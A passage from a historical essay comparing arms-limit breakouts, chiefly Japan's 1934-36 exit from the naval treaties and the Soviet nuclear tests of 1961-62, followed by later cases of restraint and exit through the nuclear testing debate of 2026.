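Dingman also holds Britain and the United States partly responsible for the failure of 1936. Roosevelt sent a senior diplomat and the chief of naval operations to London instead of the cabinet secretaries who had gone in 1930, and the British prime minister stayed away. Both governments thought they could win a naval race and had other plans for defending their interests in the Pacific. In February 1936, the United Press Association's *World’s Biggest Warship for Japan* reported that the belief persisted in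 London that Japan could not afford a very large building programme.

Their indifference helps to explain why nobody made much effort to keep Japan at the conference, but not why Japan gave notice a year before it met. A more generous offer in 1934 might have helped the moderates, but Osumi had already dismissed most of them, and Matsudaira's instructions ruled out anything less than full equality, which neither Western government was willing to offer. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, argues that the treaties had allowed Britain to yield naval supremacy to the United States gracefully, under the name of parity. Britain and the United States could accept parity with each other because neither seriously planned to fight the other, but they could not treat Japan the same way.

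Dingman also writes that nobody in Tokyo dared to stand up to the admirals after a narrowly averted military coup. The best-known coup attempt of those years began on 26 February 1936, six weeks after the walkout, so the murders of 1932 are better evidence that ministers were afraid when they made the decision.

### The navy's window and the cabinet's

The four checks produce different results for the navy and the cabinet. Naval planners saw an advantage in leaving. They intended to build battleships that the Americans could not quickly match, and had begun preparing at least eight months before the notice. The evidence for both the perceived advantage and the early preparation is about as good as it is for the Soviet Union, and the staff requirements of October 1934 are more specific than anything Khrushchev said about his bombs.

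It is less clear whether they thought the opportunity would pass. Their numerical position was getting worse, but leaving the treaties could not preserve it. Leaving did offer an advantage in ship size, but this depended mainly on the width of the canal, which would be the same in 1940 as in 1936. A planner might have feared that the Americans would accept the loss of the canal route and build giant ships first, but Fujimoto's forecast assumed that they would follow Japan's lead. In the terms of the worked example, Japan could expect a long response lag after its breakout, and there was no sign that the gain would shrink if it waited.

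The navy timed its exit to the treaty calendar. In 1930, when American building was slow and the new battleship did not exist, the Supreme Military Council chose the expiry of the London treaty as the date to leave. The Washington treaty could not lawfully end before that date either, so it is unclear whether the navy would have left sooner if it could have. Later news about American shipyards may have strengthened the navy's resolve, but the council had already chosen the date.

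The case is weaker on every point for the cabinet. No minister is on record as expecting Japan to come out ahead in a naval race. Hamaguchi and Wakatsuki had both said that Japan would lose one, and Okada had helped them secure the treaty meant to prevent one. The navy made the preparations. The change for ministers since 1930 was that refusing the navy had become more dangerous, because its officers were now united, much of the public agreed with them, and several men who had opposed the officers and their allies were dead.

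The cabinet could have waited until the end of 1935 to give notice and gone to the London conference with the Washington treaty still intact. The delay would have set the navy back one year and, if Amau was right, brought down the government.

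## What each breakout gained and cost, in tests and ships

In July 1961 Khrushchev predicted that new tests would make Soviet bombs 50 per cent more powerful for their weight. He was about right, but he did not get the German treaty that he wanted the tests to help him win. About 25 years earlier, Japan's navy minister had told the Diet in secret that giant battleships would make up for having fewer ships, which proved badly wrong.

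### The tests of 1961 and 1962

The Soviet Union carried out 138 nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, compared with 83 in all the years before the moratorium, according to yearly totals on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive. The NSAM 205 Committee (1963), a US government group that assessed the Soviet tests, listed only 110. The tests it missed were probably small, since small explosions are the hardest to detect.

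| | Autumn 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, later total | 59 | 79 |
| Tests, American count at the time | 44 | 66 |
| Above 1 megaton, American count | 14 | 20 |
| Above 10 megatons, American count | 2 | 6 |
| Yield of atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya | 86.2 megatons | 132.7 megatons |

The yields in the last row come from *Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya*, a history by Khalturin and colleagues of the Arctic islands that were the main Soviet site for large explosions. Tests elsewhere added very little to the total yield. Norris and Cochran put that total at 220 megatons for the two years in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, or 77 per cent of the yield of all Soviet tests from 1949 to 1990. Khalturin and colleagues also write that during the moratorium crews built a large new range on the islands for explosions on the scale of 100 megatons.

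The biggest test took place there on 30 October 1961. A bomber painted white to reflect the heat dropped a 50-megaton bomb that exploded about four kilometres up and accounted for more than half the total yield of that autumn's tests. Wellerstein explains that Sakharov replaced the uranium in the bomb's last stage with lead, which halved the yield and removed most of the fallout.

The bomb had little military use. It weighed about 60,000 pounds, and no Soviet missile of the time could lift it. Raising a bomb's yield from 10 to 100 megatons only about doubles the radius of its blast damage. The Soviet Union never deployed the weapon.

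### What the tests taught Soviet designers

American analysts estimated the weight of each Soviet device from the size of the explosion and the chemistry of its debris. The first full review came from the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe. It found twelve tests between 1.5 and 5 megatons, a range it thought might be connected with missiles. Three of them seemed to be proof tests of designs from 1958, which fits the backlog Khrushchev had described to McCloy. At least two others showed "modest but significant improvements", and three left debris unlike that of the rest. The panel thought the Soviet Union would need more tests to match the lightest American warheads.

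Time reported these findings more alarmingly, writing that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas and had passed the United States in some. A more detailed comparison followed in the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), which the agency prepared for a meeting on 30 July 1963. It measured progress in kilotons of yield per pound of warhead:

| Warhead weight | US before 1961 | US after 1962 | USSR before 1961 | USSR after 1962 | USSR as share of US, before and after |
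|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 lb | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 20% → 33% |
| 2,000 lb | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 90% → 52% |
| 4,000 lb | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 67% → 76% |
| 6,000 lb | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 80% → 115% |

Soviet warheads improved by 44 to 92 per cent, so Khrushchev's forecast of 50 per cent was fair. But American warheads improved too. At 2,000 pounds, Soviet warheads had almost matched the American yield before the tests, but had only about half of it afterwards. The Soviet Union did best with its heavy warheads. The SS-7, the intercontinental missile it was then deploying in numbers, carried a 3-megaton warhead and could now carry a 6-megaton one without further testing.

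Even the Soviet lead in heavy warheads is doubtful. The CIA gave an error of 20 to 30 per cent for yields above 100 kilotons, which is larger than the Soviet lead at 6,000 pounds. It also said that its estimates tended to credit the Soviet Union with the most the data would allow. For example, it estimated that a 100-megaton warhead would weigh about 25,000 pounds, which works out to 4 kilotons per pound. The real bomb weighed 60,000 pounds, so at 100 megatons it would have yielded about 1.7 kilotons per pound, though the comparison is not exact because part of that weight was casing. American designers thought they could build a 50 to 60-megaton device at 30,000 pounds without testing, which would yield at least as much per pound as the Soviet bomb.

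Bigger warheads also did little to solve the Soviet Union's main strategic problem. The CIA calculated that a 1.2-megaton explosion would severely damage an American missile silo from 0.43 miles away, and a 100-megaton one from 1.9 miles. Multiplying the yield by 83 extended the range about four and a half times. The agency thought better accuracy would help more. Most Soviet missile sites were still unprotected. Wellerstein links the same weakness to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962, which would hardly have been necessary if the tests had fixed it.

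The results on missile defence were modest too. In September 1961, American analysts had guessed that it was the Soviet Union's most urgent technical reason for testing. Norris and Cochran identify five tests that were probably for missile defence, two on 27 October 1961 and three a year later, during the Cuban missile crisis. The CIA counted six Soviet tests above 100,000 feet and ten American ones. The effects on radar and warheads differed with each new height and yield, and neither side had enough data to be confident that a defence would work. Either side could still build one, but it would have to be bigger and more expensive than might be necessary.

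The NSAM 205 Committee reached a similar judgement on smaller weapons. In February 1963 it found no advance of major military significance in the thermonuclear devices below one megaton. That August it said much the same about light fission warheads for battlefield and defensive use, although these had clearly improved.

Politics may have influenced some of these assessments. In early 1962 Kennedy had to justify new American tests, and Soviet progress helped his case. In the summer of 1963 he had to persuade the Senate that it was safe to stop testing. But the classified reports changed less than the public mood. Bethe's panel had already noted in January 1962 that the Soviet Union was behind in light warheads.

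### Fourteen days and 236 days

Kennedy authorized underground tests on 5 September 1961, four days after the first Soviet explosion, and the first took place in Nevada on 15 September. The response lag for underground testing was only 14 days because the Atomic Energy Commission already had some small devices ready. These tests could not match the Soviet series, since the devices were far below a megaton and an explosion in a tunnel cannot show how one in the sky affects radar.

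The United States resumed atmospheric testing on 25 April 1962, 236 days after the Soviet Union did. The Soviet series of 1961 lasted about two months, so Soviet weapon designers had months to study the results before the American atmospheric tests began.

Kennedy could have shortened this lag. He did not announce preparations for atmospheric tests until 2 November 1961, 62 days after the first Soviet explosion, and he approved the series itself only on 2 March 1962. He gave the main dates in a broadcast that day, printed in The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). His science adviser, Wiesner, saw no critical need for the series. Wiesner's *DOD Study on Atmospheric Testing* cited an expert panel's view that underground tests would allow most weapons development to continue, though at greater cost and difficulty. The government also lacked a suitable site until Britain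 offered Christmas Island, Time reported, because the old Pacific sites were too small and too close to inhabited islands. Kennedy was in no hurry to announce a decision before the site was ready, because an early announcement would give opponents longer to protest.

The American series, Operation Dominic, comprised more than 30 explosions by October 1962. Their total yield was about 40 megatons, less than that of the Soviet Union's largest single test. The United States never matched the Soviet breakout in megatons exploded, but it had little to catch up on in warhead quality, because it had entered the moratorium ahead and stayed ahead in the lighter classes.

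A faster American response would not have interrupted the first Soviet series either. After 1963, American planners tried to be ready to test their largest devices within 90 days of an order, but a well-prepared rival could complete a two-month series in that time. The planners could only hope to deter such a rival by promising that its lead would be brief.

About 60 per cent of the Soviet yield came in 1962. The N.Z. Press Association's *Kennedy Prefers Treaty To Tests* reports that Khrushchev warned that March that American atmospheric tests would "undoubtedly" lead him to hold another series. He began it on 1 August, while the American series, Dominic, was under way. Because both countries were testing by then, what Soviet designers learned from the new series cannot be credited to a head start.

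### From the tests to the treaty of 1963

In his March broadcast, Kennedy offered to cancel the American series if the Soviet Union signed a full test ban, with inspection, before late April. He also said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He had looked into keeping the laboratories ready to test during another pause and concluded it was impossible, because good scientists would not stay on a project that might never happen.

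The treaty of 5 August 1963 (Burr and Montford) was less ambitious. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could go on testing underground. Allowing underground tests avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked the Geneva talks. According to the CIA's briefing, the existing American network had a good chance of detecting any atmospheric test of five kilotons or more over the Soviet Union or China, and the first detection satellites were due later that year.

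The treaty's terms also suited what each side had already learned. Underground tests are too small to develop giant bombs, so the United States had to choose between the treaty and a superbomb. The Pentagon had formally asked for a superbomb in March 1963, but Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told Congress that the country had "no great interest" in such weapons. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted a 100-megaton bomb but accepted an assurance that designers could build a 50-megaton one without testing it. The Soviet Union could catch up in light warheads through several years of underground tests.

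On 3 September 1961, two days after the first Soviet test, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that required no new inspection. He refused. He accepted a very similar ban 23 months later, after the Soviet Union had carried out its two largest years of testing.

The best argument that the breakout benefited the Soviet Union is that it got both its tests and a treaty. Soviet weapons designers tested their backlog and nearly doubled the yield of some warheads. The government then helped to negotiate a treaty that banned atmospheric tests by all signatories. Breaking the moratorium had damaged trust, but this did not prevent an agreement, and the treaty required no inspectors on Soviet soil, as the government had wanted all along.

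The tests failed at their main purpose. Khrushchev's December deadline passed without a German peace treaty, and Western troops stayed in Berlin. The breakout also gave the United States a reason to test in the air, and in the 2,000-pound weapon class, American designers gained more from testing than Soviet designers did. The United States spent the next decade maintaining aircraft casings for giant test bombs and practising with them, so that another breakout would give the Soviet Union a smaller lead. Kennedy's view that such readiness was impossible proved too pessimistic, at least for equipment.

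The tests also harmed people outside both governments. Sakharov had estimated in 1958 that each megaton, even from a "clean" bomb, would cause about 6,600 early deaths over 8,000 years. At that rate, the 220 megatons would cause about 1.5 million. The figure depends on adding up tiny doses over that whole period, and nobody could identify the victims, but Sakharov took it seriously enough to change the design of the largest bomb.

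The Soviet Union seems to have made a real technical gain with moderate drawbacks, but it gained much less relative to the United States. Khrushchev might have judged the tests a disappointment, since he had wanted them to change Western policy that autumn.

### Japan's share of American tonnage

Japan's gains and losses took much longer to appear. Across all classes, the treaties allowed Japan about 763,000 tons of warships and the United States 1,186,000. If both countries had stayed in and built everything they were permitted, Japan would have had roughly 64 per cent of the American tonnage.

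Japan's actual position in 1934 was better, because the Americans had not built up to their limits. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* describes how President Herbert Hoover and Congress rejected one building plan after another between 1930 and 1933. In late 1930 the US navy's planners believed they were weaker relative to Britain and Japan than at any time since 1921. By 1936 the first ships built under Roosevelt were closing the gap, and Japan's ratio in heavy cruisers was due to be down to 68 per cent.

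Freed from the limits, Japan built fast enough to halt this decline for a time. At the end of 1941 the Japanese navy put its strength at about 70 per cent of the American total, but it expected a steep fall:

| | Japan's share of American tonnage | American strength as a multiple of Japan's |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits, fully built | 64% | 1.55 |
| End of 1941 | 70% | 1.43 |
| 1942, forecast | 65% | 1.54 |
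| 1943, forecast | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1944, forecast | 30% | 3.3 |

Two American laws lay behind the forecast. The Naval Expansion Act of May 1938 raised the navy's authorized strength by about 20 per cent. The navy's wartime report, reprinted in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, calls the Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940 the largest single building programme any country had ever undertaken, adding about 70 per cent to American combat tonnage. If the Japanese fleet had stayed the same size, that law alone would have cut it from 70 to 41 per cent of American tonnage. Ships approved earlier and still under construction would account for much of the remaining decline in the forecast.

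Both laws exceeded the old treaty limits, but Japan's exit was not the only cause of either. By 1938 Japan had invaded China, and its aircraft had sunk an American gunboat there. In 1940 the main fear was that Germany would defeat Britain and the Royal Navy would disappear. EBSCO's *United States Begins Building a Two-Ocean Navy* attributes support for a larger fleet to threats from both Germany and Japan.

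Some people had predicted an American build-up when the Japanese delegation walked out in January 1936. United Press Association's *The Withdrawal* quotes the British naval correspondent Hector Bywater, who thought the walkout made completion of the American programme inevitable and that the United States would have the world's greatest navy by 1942. Tokyo newspapers said Japan was not afraid of a race and looked forward to a boom in the arms industry. Japanese financiers, who would have to lend the money, were uneasy.

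### Yamato and Musashi

The battleships meant to make numbers less important entered service only after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The navy commissioned Yamato on 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack, and Musashi on 5 August 1942. Each displaced about 64,000 tons, carried nine 18.1-inch guns, and could reach about 27 knots, short of the 30 that the Naval General Staff had asked for in 1934.

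The Americans never armed a battleship with 18-inch guns, though Fujimoto had expected them to by 1941. Their largest new battleships, the Iowa class, carried 16-inch guns and could use the Panama Canal. Japan therefore held its lead in gun size throughout the war, but gained almost nothing from it. Neither Yamato nor Musashi ever fought an American battleship. American carrier aircraft sank Musashi in October 1944 and Yamato in April 1945.

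The two ships also took resources that the navy needed elsewhere. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, paying for them crowded out small escorts, and the navy entered the war at least two thousand combat and engineering officers short. Dingman's U.S. Naval Institute history calls the class a waste of money. He argues that the navy's fixation on one decisive battle led it to neglect intelligence and anti-submarine warfare, which might have saved its merchant fleet.

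Leaving the treaties helped Japan more with aircraft carriers. Shokaku and Zuikaku, two large carriers that entered service in 1941, would have put Japan well over its treaty limit of 81,000 tons for carriers. Both were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

### The falling ratio and the decision for war

Japan's navy forecast that the American fleet would pass 1.5 times the strength of its own in 1942, a ratio the navy's old rule treated as enough for an attack. Officers who believed in the rule could see 1941 as Japan's last year with a reasonable chance. By 1944 they would face a fleet more than three times the size of their own.

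Nagano, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, made the argument at a meeting of senior army and navy officers on 4 November 1941. He said that if matters went on as they were, Japan would lose its capacity to fight and end up at a great strategic disadvantage. He supported the ongoing talks with Washington, but wanted the forces ready in case diplomacy failed.

The ratio was only part of the reason Japan chose war. In the summer of 1941 the United States had cut off Japan's oil, and the navy was using up its reserves. Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, describes Japan's alternatives to war that autumn as economic suffocation or surrendering its empire on the Asian mainland. The embargo forced Japan to decide in 1941, and the forecast helps explain why its leaders did not use the remaining oil to wait for a better moment, since each year would bring more American ships.

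This was the kind of closing window Fearon's model describes, and it was partly real. United Press Association's *Naval Strength* reports that Frank Knox, the US navy secretary, testified in March 1941 that the American fleet totaled 1.25 million tons and the German, Italian and Japanese fleets together totaled 1.835 million. He said the major new ships would not be ready until 1946. Knox was asking Congress for money and had reason to sound worried, but his figures support the Japanese view that most of America's naval strength was still on order.

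Japan had faced no such deadline in 1934. It helped create one by leaving the treaties, because they had limited both its own fleet and the American fleet that its planners now feared.

### Did leaving pay?

A defender of the exit could point out that Japan went to war with 70 per cent of American tonnage instead of 64, while the United States had to divide its ships between two oceans. With its new carriers, Japan crippled the American battle fleet at Pearl Harbor and conquered most of South-East Asia within six months. The exit also ended the freeze on American bases in the western Pacific, but this harmed Japan less than it might have. Andrade thinks Congress would not have paid for the bases the US Navy wanted even without a treaty ban.

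The treaties probably would not have protected Japan for long either. After the fall of France, no American government would have kept its fleet within limits set in 1930. If the London treaty had still been in force, the United States could have used its clause on building by outside powers to exceed them. Japan would then have had the right to expand in proportion, but it lacked the shipyards and the money to do so.

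These arguments make the exit look less harmful, but they don't show that Japan gained from it. The extra six percentage points lasted about a year by the navy's own forecast, and they had value only because Japan went to war. Nomura's committee had warned in 1928 that a fixed ratio restrained a richer rival, and the forecast of 30 per cent proved the committee right. Staying in the treaty system might not have prevented the American programme of 1940, but it would have made the 1938 programme harder to pass and saved Japan the cost of two battleships that hardly fought. Dingman notes that postwar Japanese historians came to see the treaty years as a time when Japan prospered and grew stronger relative to its rivals.

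## Limits that held, and other exits

Starting from the breakouts of 1934 and 1961 creates a selection problem, because it tends to miss governments that felt the same temptation but kept to a limit, which left historians less to write about. The two cases can show what leaders were thinking before they left a limit, but not how often a strategic opportunity leads to a breakout.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there have been 100 arms limits and ten ended in a breakout. Historians examine the ten and find that leaders saw a window in eight of them. Two very different worlds fit that finding:

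| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Window, and a breakout | 8 | 8 |
| Window, but the limit held | 8 | 72 |
| No window, but a breakout | 2 | 2 |
| No window, and the limit held | 82 | 18 |
| Chance of breakout with a window | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of breakout without one | 2% | 10% |

In World A, a window makes a breakout about twenty times as likely. In World B it makes no difference, and most breakouts follow windows only because most limits have them. We would need to count the limits that held to tell which world is real, because more research on the ten breakouts would not settle it.

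In March 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Carl Robichaud quotes the remark in an essay in *Asterisk* magazine. France had exploded its first bomb a month earlier, and Healey was generalizing from four countries that had all gone ahead. Three years later Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy a list of eight more states that might have the bomb by 1973. Four of the eight, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built one. South Africa did, and dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today because, Robichaud argues, most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them.

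Limits that held are a selected group too. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states mostly sign limits that they can monitor well enough to remove the temptation to arm. A high survival rate among those limits would be weak evidence that one much more tempting to break would also hold. The most useful cases of restraint are therefore those with evidence that someone in the government badly wanted to break out.

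### American restraint, 1958 to 1961

The United States did not break the moratorium it shared with the Soviet Union, although many officials wanted to. According to Burr and Montford, the Pentagon constantly pressed Eisenhower to resume testing, and critics of the moratorium developed elaborate theories about how the Soviet Union could test in secret. Misleading new American data also made the moratorium look riskier than it was, by suggesting that the Geneva experts had understated how hard it was to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

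After December 1959 the United States was free to resume nuclear tests as long as it announced them beforehand, but it did not test for another twenty months.

Kennedy faced even stronger pressure to test than Eisenhower had. In August 1961 a scientific panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found no technical need so urgent that the United States could not wait. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. If the panel was right, the officials who wanted to test were exaggerating the gain from testing. The United States was ahead in light warheads, and a few more months without tests would not have changed that. In the terms of the worked example, *a* was small and was not about to shrink.

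Both presidents also saw disadvantages in testing first. Eisenhower had told his National Security Council in 1954 that people abroad saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a moratorium would put the Russians in a difficult position. Kennedy wanted a test ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. He feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and an American test would have made it harder to ask other countries to abstain.

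The American record also shows that preparation is weak evidence of a planned breakout. The Atomic Energy Commission had devices ready in September 1961, and a historian who knew only that might wrongly conclude that Washington had been planning one.

Two American presidents resisted strong pressure to resume testing for almost three years, but nobody knows whether Kennedy would have kept resisting through 1962. Officials had discussed a test in June 1961, and Khrushchev resumed testing before Kennedy had to decide.

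The pressure returned with the treaty of 1963. That April the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could keep its superiority only with "an energetic test program in all environments". McNamara thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty than with one. The Chiefs accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The treaty's three original parties have not tested in the atmosphere since, but they could keep developing new warheads underground, so complying never required much restraint.

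### Japan under the Washington treaty

In the 1920s Japan already had the grievance that its navy later used to justify leaving the treaty limits, but its government stayed within them. In June 1921 a special naval committee resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" a fleet 70 per cent as large as America's. Tomosaburo Kato overruled the committee a few months later. According to Oh, Kato could do so because he had enormous prestige in the navy and had first won over its senior officers, above all Fleet Admiral Togo, who had destroyed the Russian fleet in 1905. Kato conceded that his critics were right from the standpoint of naval defence alone, but he thought security also depended on industry, trade and good relations with the United States and Britain.

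The American ban on Japanese immigration in 1924 set off protests across Japan. Kijuro Shidehara, who became foreign minister that year, saw no point in pressing the complaint because he thought further protest would not change American policy and would only inflame opinion in both countries during an American election year. Public anger gradually died down, and the naval limits were unaffected.

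It is less clear that Japan's leaders gave up a strategic opportunity. Leaving in the 1920s would have broken the treaty and freed the United States to start a race in capital ships. Staying had more concrete benefits, including access to foreign loans and a better reputation. The delegates in 1921 had hoped to remove the "stigma of a militaristic and aggressive nation".

Japan also put its effort into the classes of ship that the Washington treaty had left uncapped, and into improving the quality of its ships, which Oh considers a reasonable way to make up for smaller numbers. These options had made the Washington caps easier for the navy to bear. The London treaty's new caps removed most of them in 1930, though they did not create the navy's opposition.

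### The halt in nuclear explosions since the 1990s

The longest-lasting case in this comparison is the present halt in nuclear testing. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, and all the other nuclear powers except North Korea held their last tests between 1990 and 1998. Spaulding (2026), in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, calculated that by 14 January 2026 the world had gone eight years, four months and 11 days without a known nuclear explosion. That was the longest gap since the first explosion in 1945. The last test was North Korea's sixth, in September 2017.

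The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion but is not in force. It takes effect only after 44 listed states have ratified it. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, count nine that have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The American Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The halt therefore rests on separate national statements, as the moratorium of 1958 did, but more than 300 stations now monitor it, and they detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

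Spaulding works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that opposes testing, and argues that the halt has lasted partly because weapons scientists no longer need explosions. They run computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. China, Russia and the United States all do this. Nobody seriously doubts that the weapons would go off, and the open questions are about small departures from a weapon's designed yield as it ages. The heads of the American weapons laboratories agree they do not need explosive tests to keep the arsenal reliable, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

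This is close to the plan that Khrushchev rejected when Sakharov proposed it in 1958. The American laboratories have avoided the pressure of a Soviet-style backlog for more than thirty years. But their success also makes the halt weaker evidence of restraint, because it held while nuclear tests were losing much of their value to the most advanced states.

China is probably the most tempted to resume testing. Russia has carried out fewer tests than the United States, and China far fewer (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026), so each new explosion would teach Chinese designers more. Experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use their tests to catch up. On this view, the United States stays within the limit because it is ahead, whereas in 1958 the Pentagon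 wanted to test in order to keep its lead. China has less to protect, yet it has not tested openly since 1996, even though its arsenal is now growing quickly. This may be the best evidence that the halt restrains anyone, though it would be much weaker if China had been testing in secret.

### Where the halt stood in late 2026

Russia was the first of the big powers to loosen its commitment to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2023 it withdrew its ratification, blaming the United States for never ratifying the treaty, and said it would test only if the United States did. The Soviet government had made a similar promise in 1959, which Khrushchev broke in 1961.

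On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. He had given the order to the Department of War, but Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests warheads. Some people thought he meant missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "noncritical explosions" involving the other parts of a weapon. Moscow took the announcement seriously enough to ask its security council for options for resuming tests, according to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*.

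American officials gave a reason in February 2026, when they accused Russia and China of testing in secret and said that China had exploded a device at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that the United States would return to testing at low yields to match them. "We're not going to remain at an intolerable disadvantage," he said, according to the AFP report *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026). He gave no date and left the decision to Trump.

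The evidence on China is inconclusive. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75, which Yeaw called a probable explosion, muffled by a large underground chamber. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the monitoring network, said the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which his staff could confidently identify a cause. China called the charge "outright lies", and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of the site.

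The case against Russia is older. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes a 2020 State Department finding that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield. The department did not know how many of them, if any, had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction in 2019. Schneider also quotes the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in 2019 that such testing would help Russia improve its weapons, while the United States gave up the same benefit by keeping to zero yield. Spaulding replies that such tiny tests offer little to a country that can already do advanced subcritical work. That argument weakens the accusation and the American case for copying the tests about equally.

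By the autumn of 2026 the United States, one of the main participants in the halt on open nuclear testing, had said it intended to end the halt, but had not yet done so. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. This non-nuclear experiment was meant to help detect muffled explosions of the kind the agency says China carried out. A few days later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pressing China to agree that each side could visit the other's nuclear sites. On 9 October Daryl Kimball said that no state was openly violating the test ban treaty, which by then had 188 signatures (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). As late as 20 November the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey was urging the United States to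 start testing again, according to Bolt (2026), in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again*.

The American threat to test does not look like a response to a closing window, since no official quoted in these reports argued that a test would be worth more now than in a few years. The officials argue that rivals have already broken the limit in secret and that the United States suffers by keeping to it. In Iklé's terms, low-yield tests would be a restorative response, since they would match what Russia and China are supposed to have done. But if China and Russia have complied, an American test would be the first breakout, and Russia could then test without breaking its promise. The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that any resumption of testing could set off reciprocal tests (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear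 weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

### Three other departures

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had barred Washington and Moscow from building nationwide missile defences since 1972. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the danger now came from terrorists and from hostile states with a few missiles. His explanation is credible, because North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998 and Congress had voted for a national missile defence the following year. The timing mostly suited the American programme, and construction of an interceptor site in Alaska began within days of the treaty's end. Russia was not about to overtake the United States in this field, so Washington did not face a closing window. Russia's weakness also made leaving easier.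 Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and Russia's main formal response was to abandon START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect.

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to make nuclear weapons, the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea had given notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect, so it claimed that only one day was left. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. International inspectors had discovered in the 1990s that North Korea was cheating by secretly extracting plutonium, and in October 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium as well. Fuel deliveries under a 1994 deal then stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.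 It blamed American hostility, and it had some reason for fear, because Bush had grouped it with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil" and was preparing to invade Iraq. Those months could also be seen as an opportunity, since American forces were busy elsewhere, but without North Korean documents nobody can say whether its leaders saw one. The collapse of the 1994 deal explains the timing at least as well.

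The Soviet Union never left the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons, but it secretly violated the convention for most of the next twenty years. It expanded its programme, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and the government blamed bad meat. The secret began to come out when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The simplest explanation for the violations is that cheating was easy, because the convention had no inspectors. Leaving openly would also have given the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, a reason to start again. Neither a window nor a new threat explains the violations well, because the American renunciation meant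 that no rival was catching up, although some of the Soviet scientists later said they had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

### What counts of treaty exits can show

Statistics could in principle solve the selection problem, because a large collection of treaties includes those that nobody left. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) was an early attempt to use such evidence. Helfer found that withdrawal clauses are pervasive and that scholars had largely ignored them. His article tabulates when states used them and distinguishes exit from breach. An exit clause gives a state a "lawful, public mechanism" for ending its obligations, according to a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005). The state usually needs nobody else's consent to use it.

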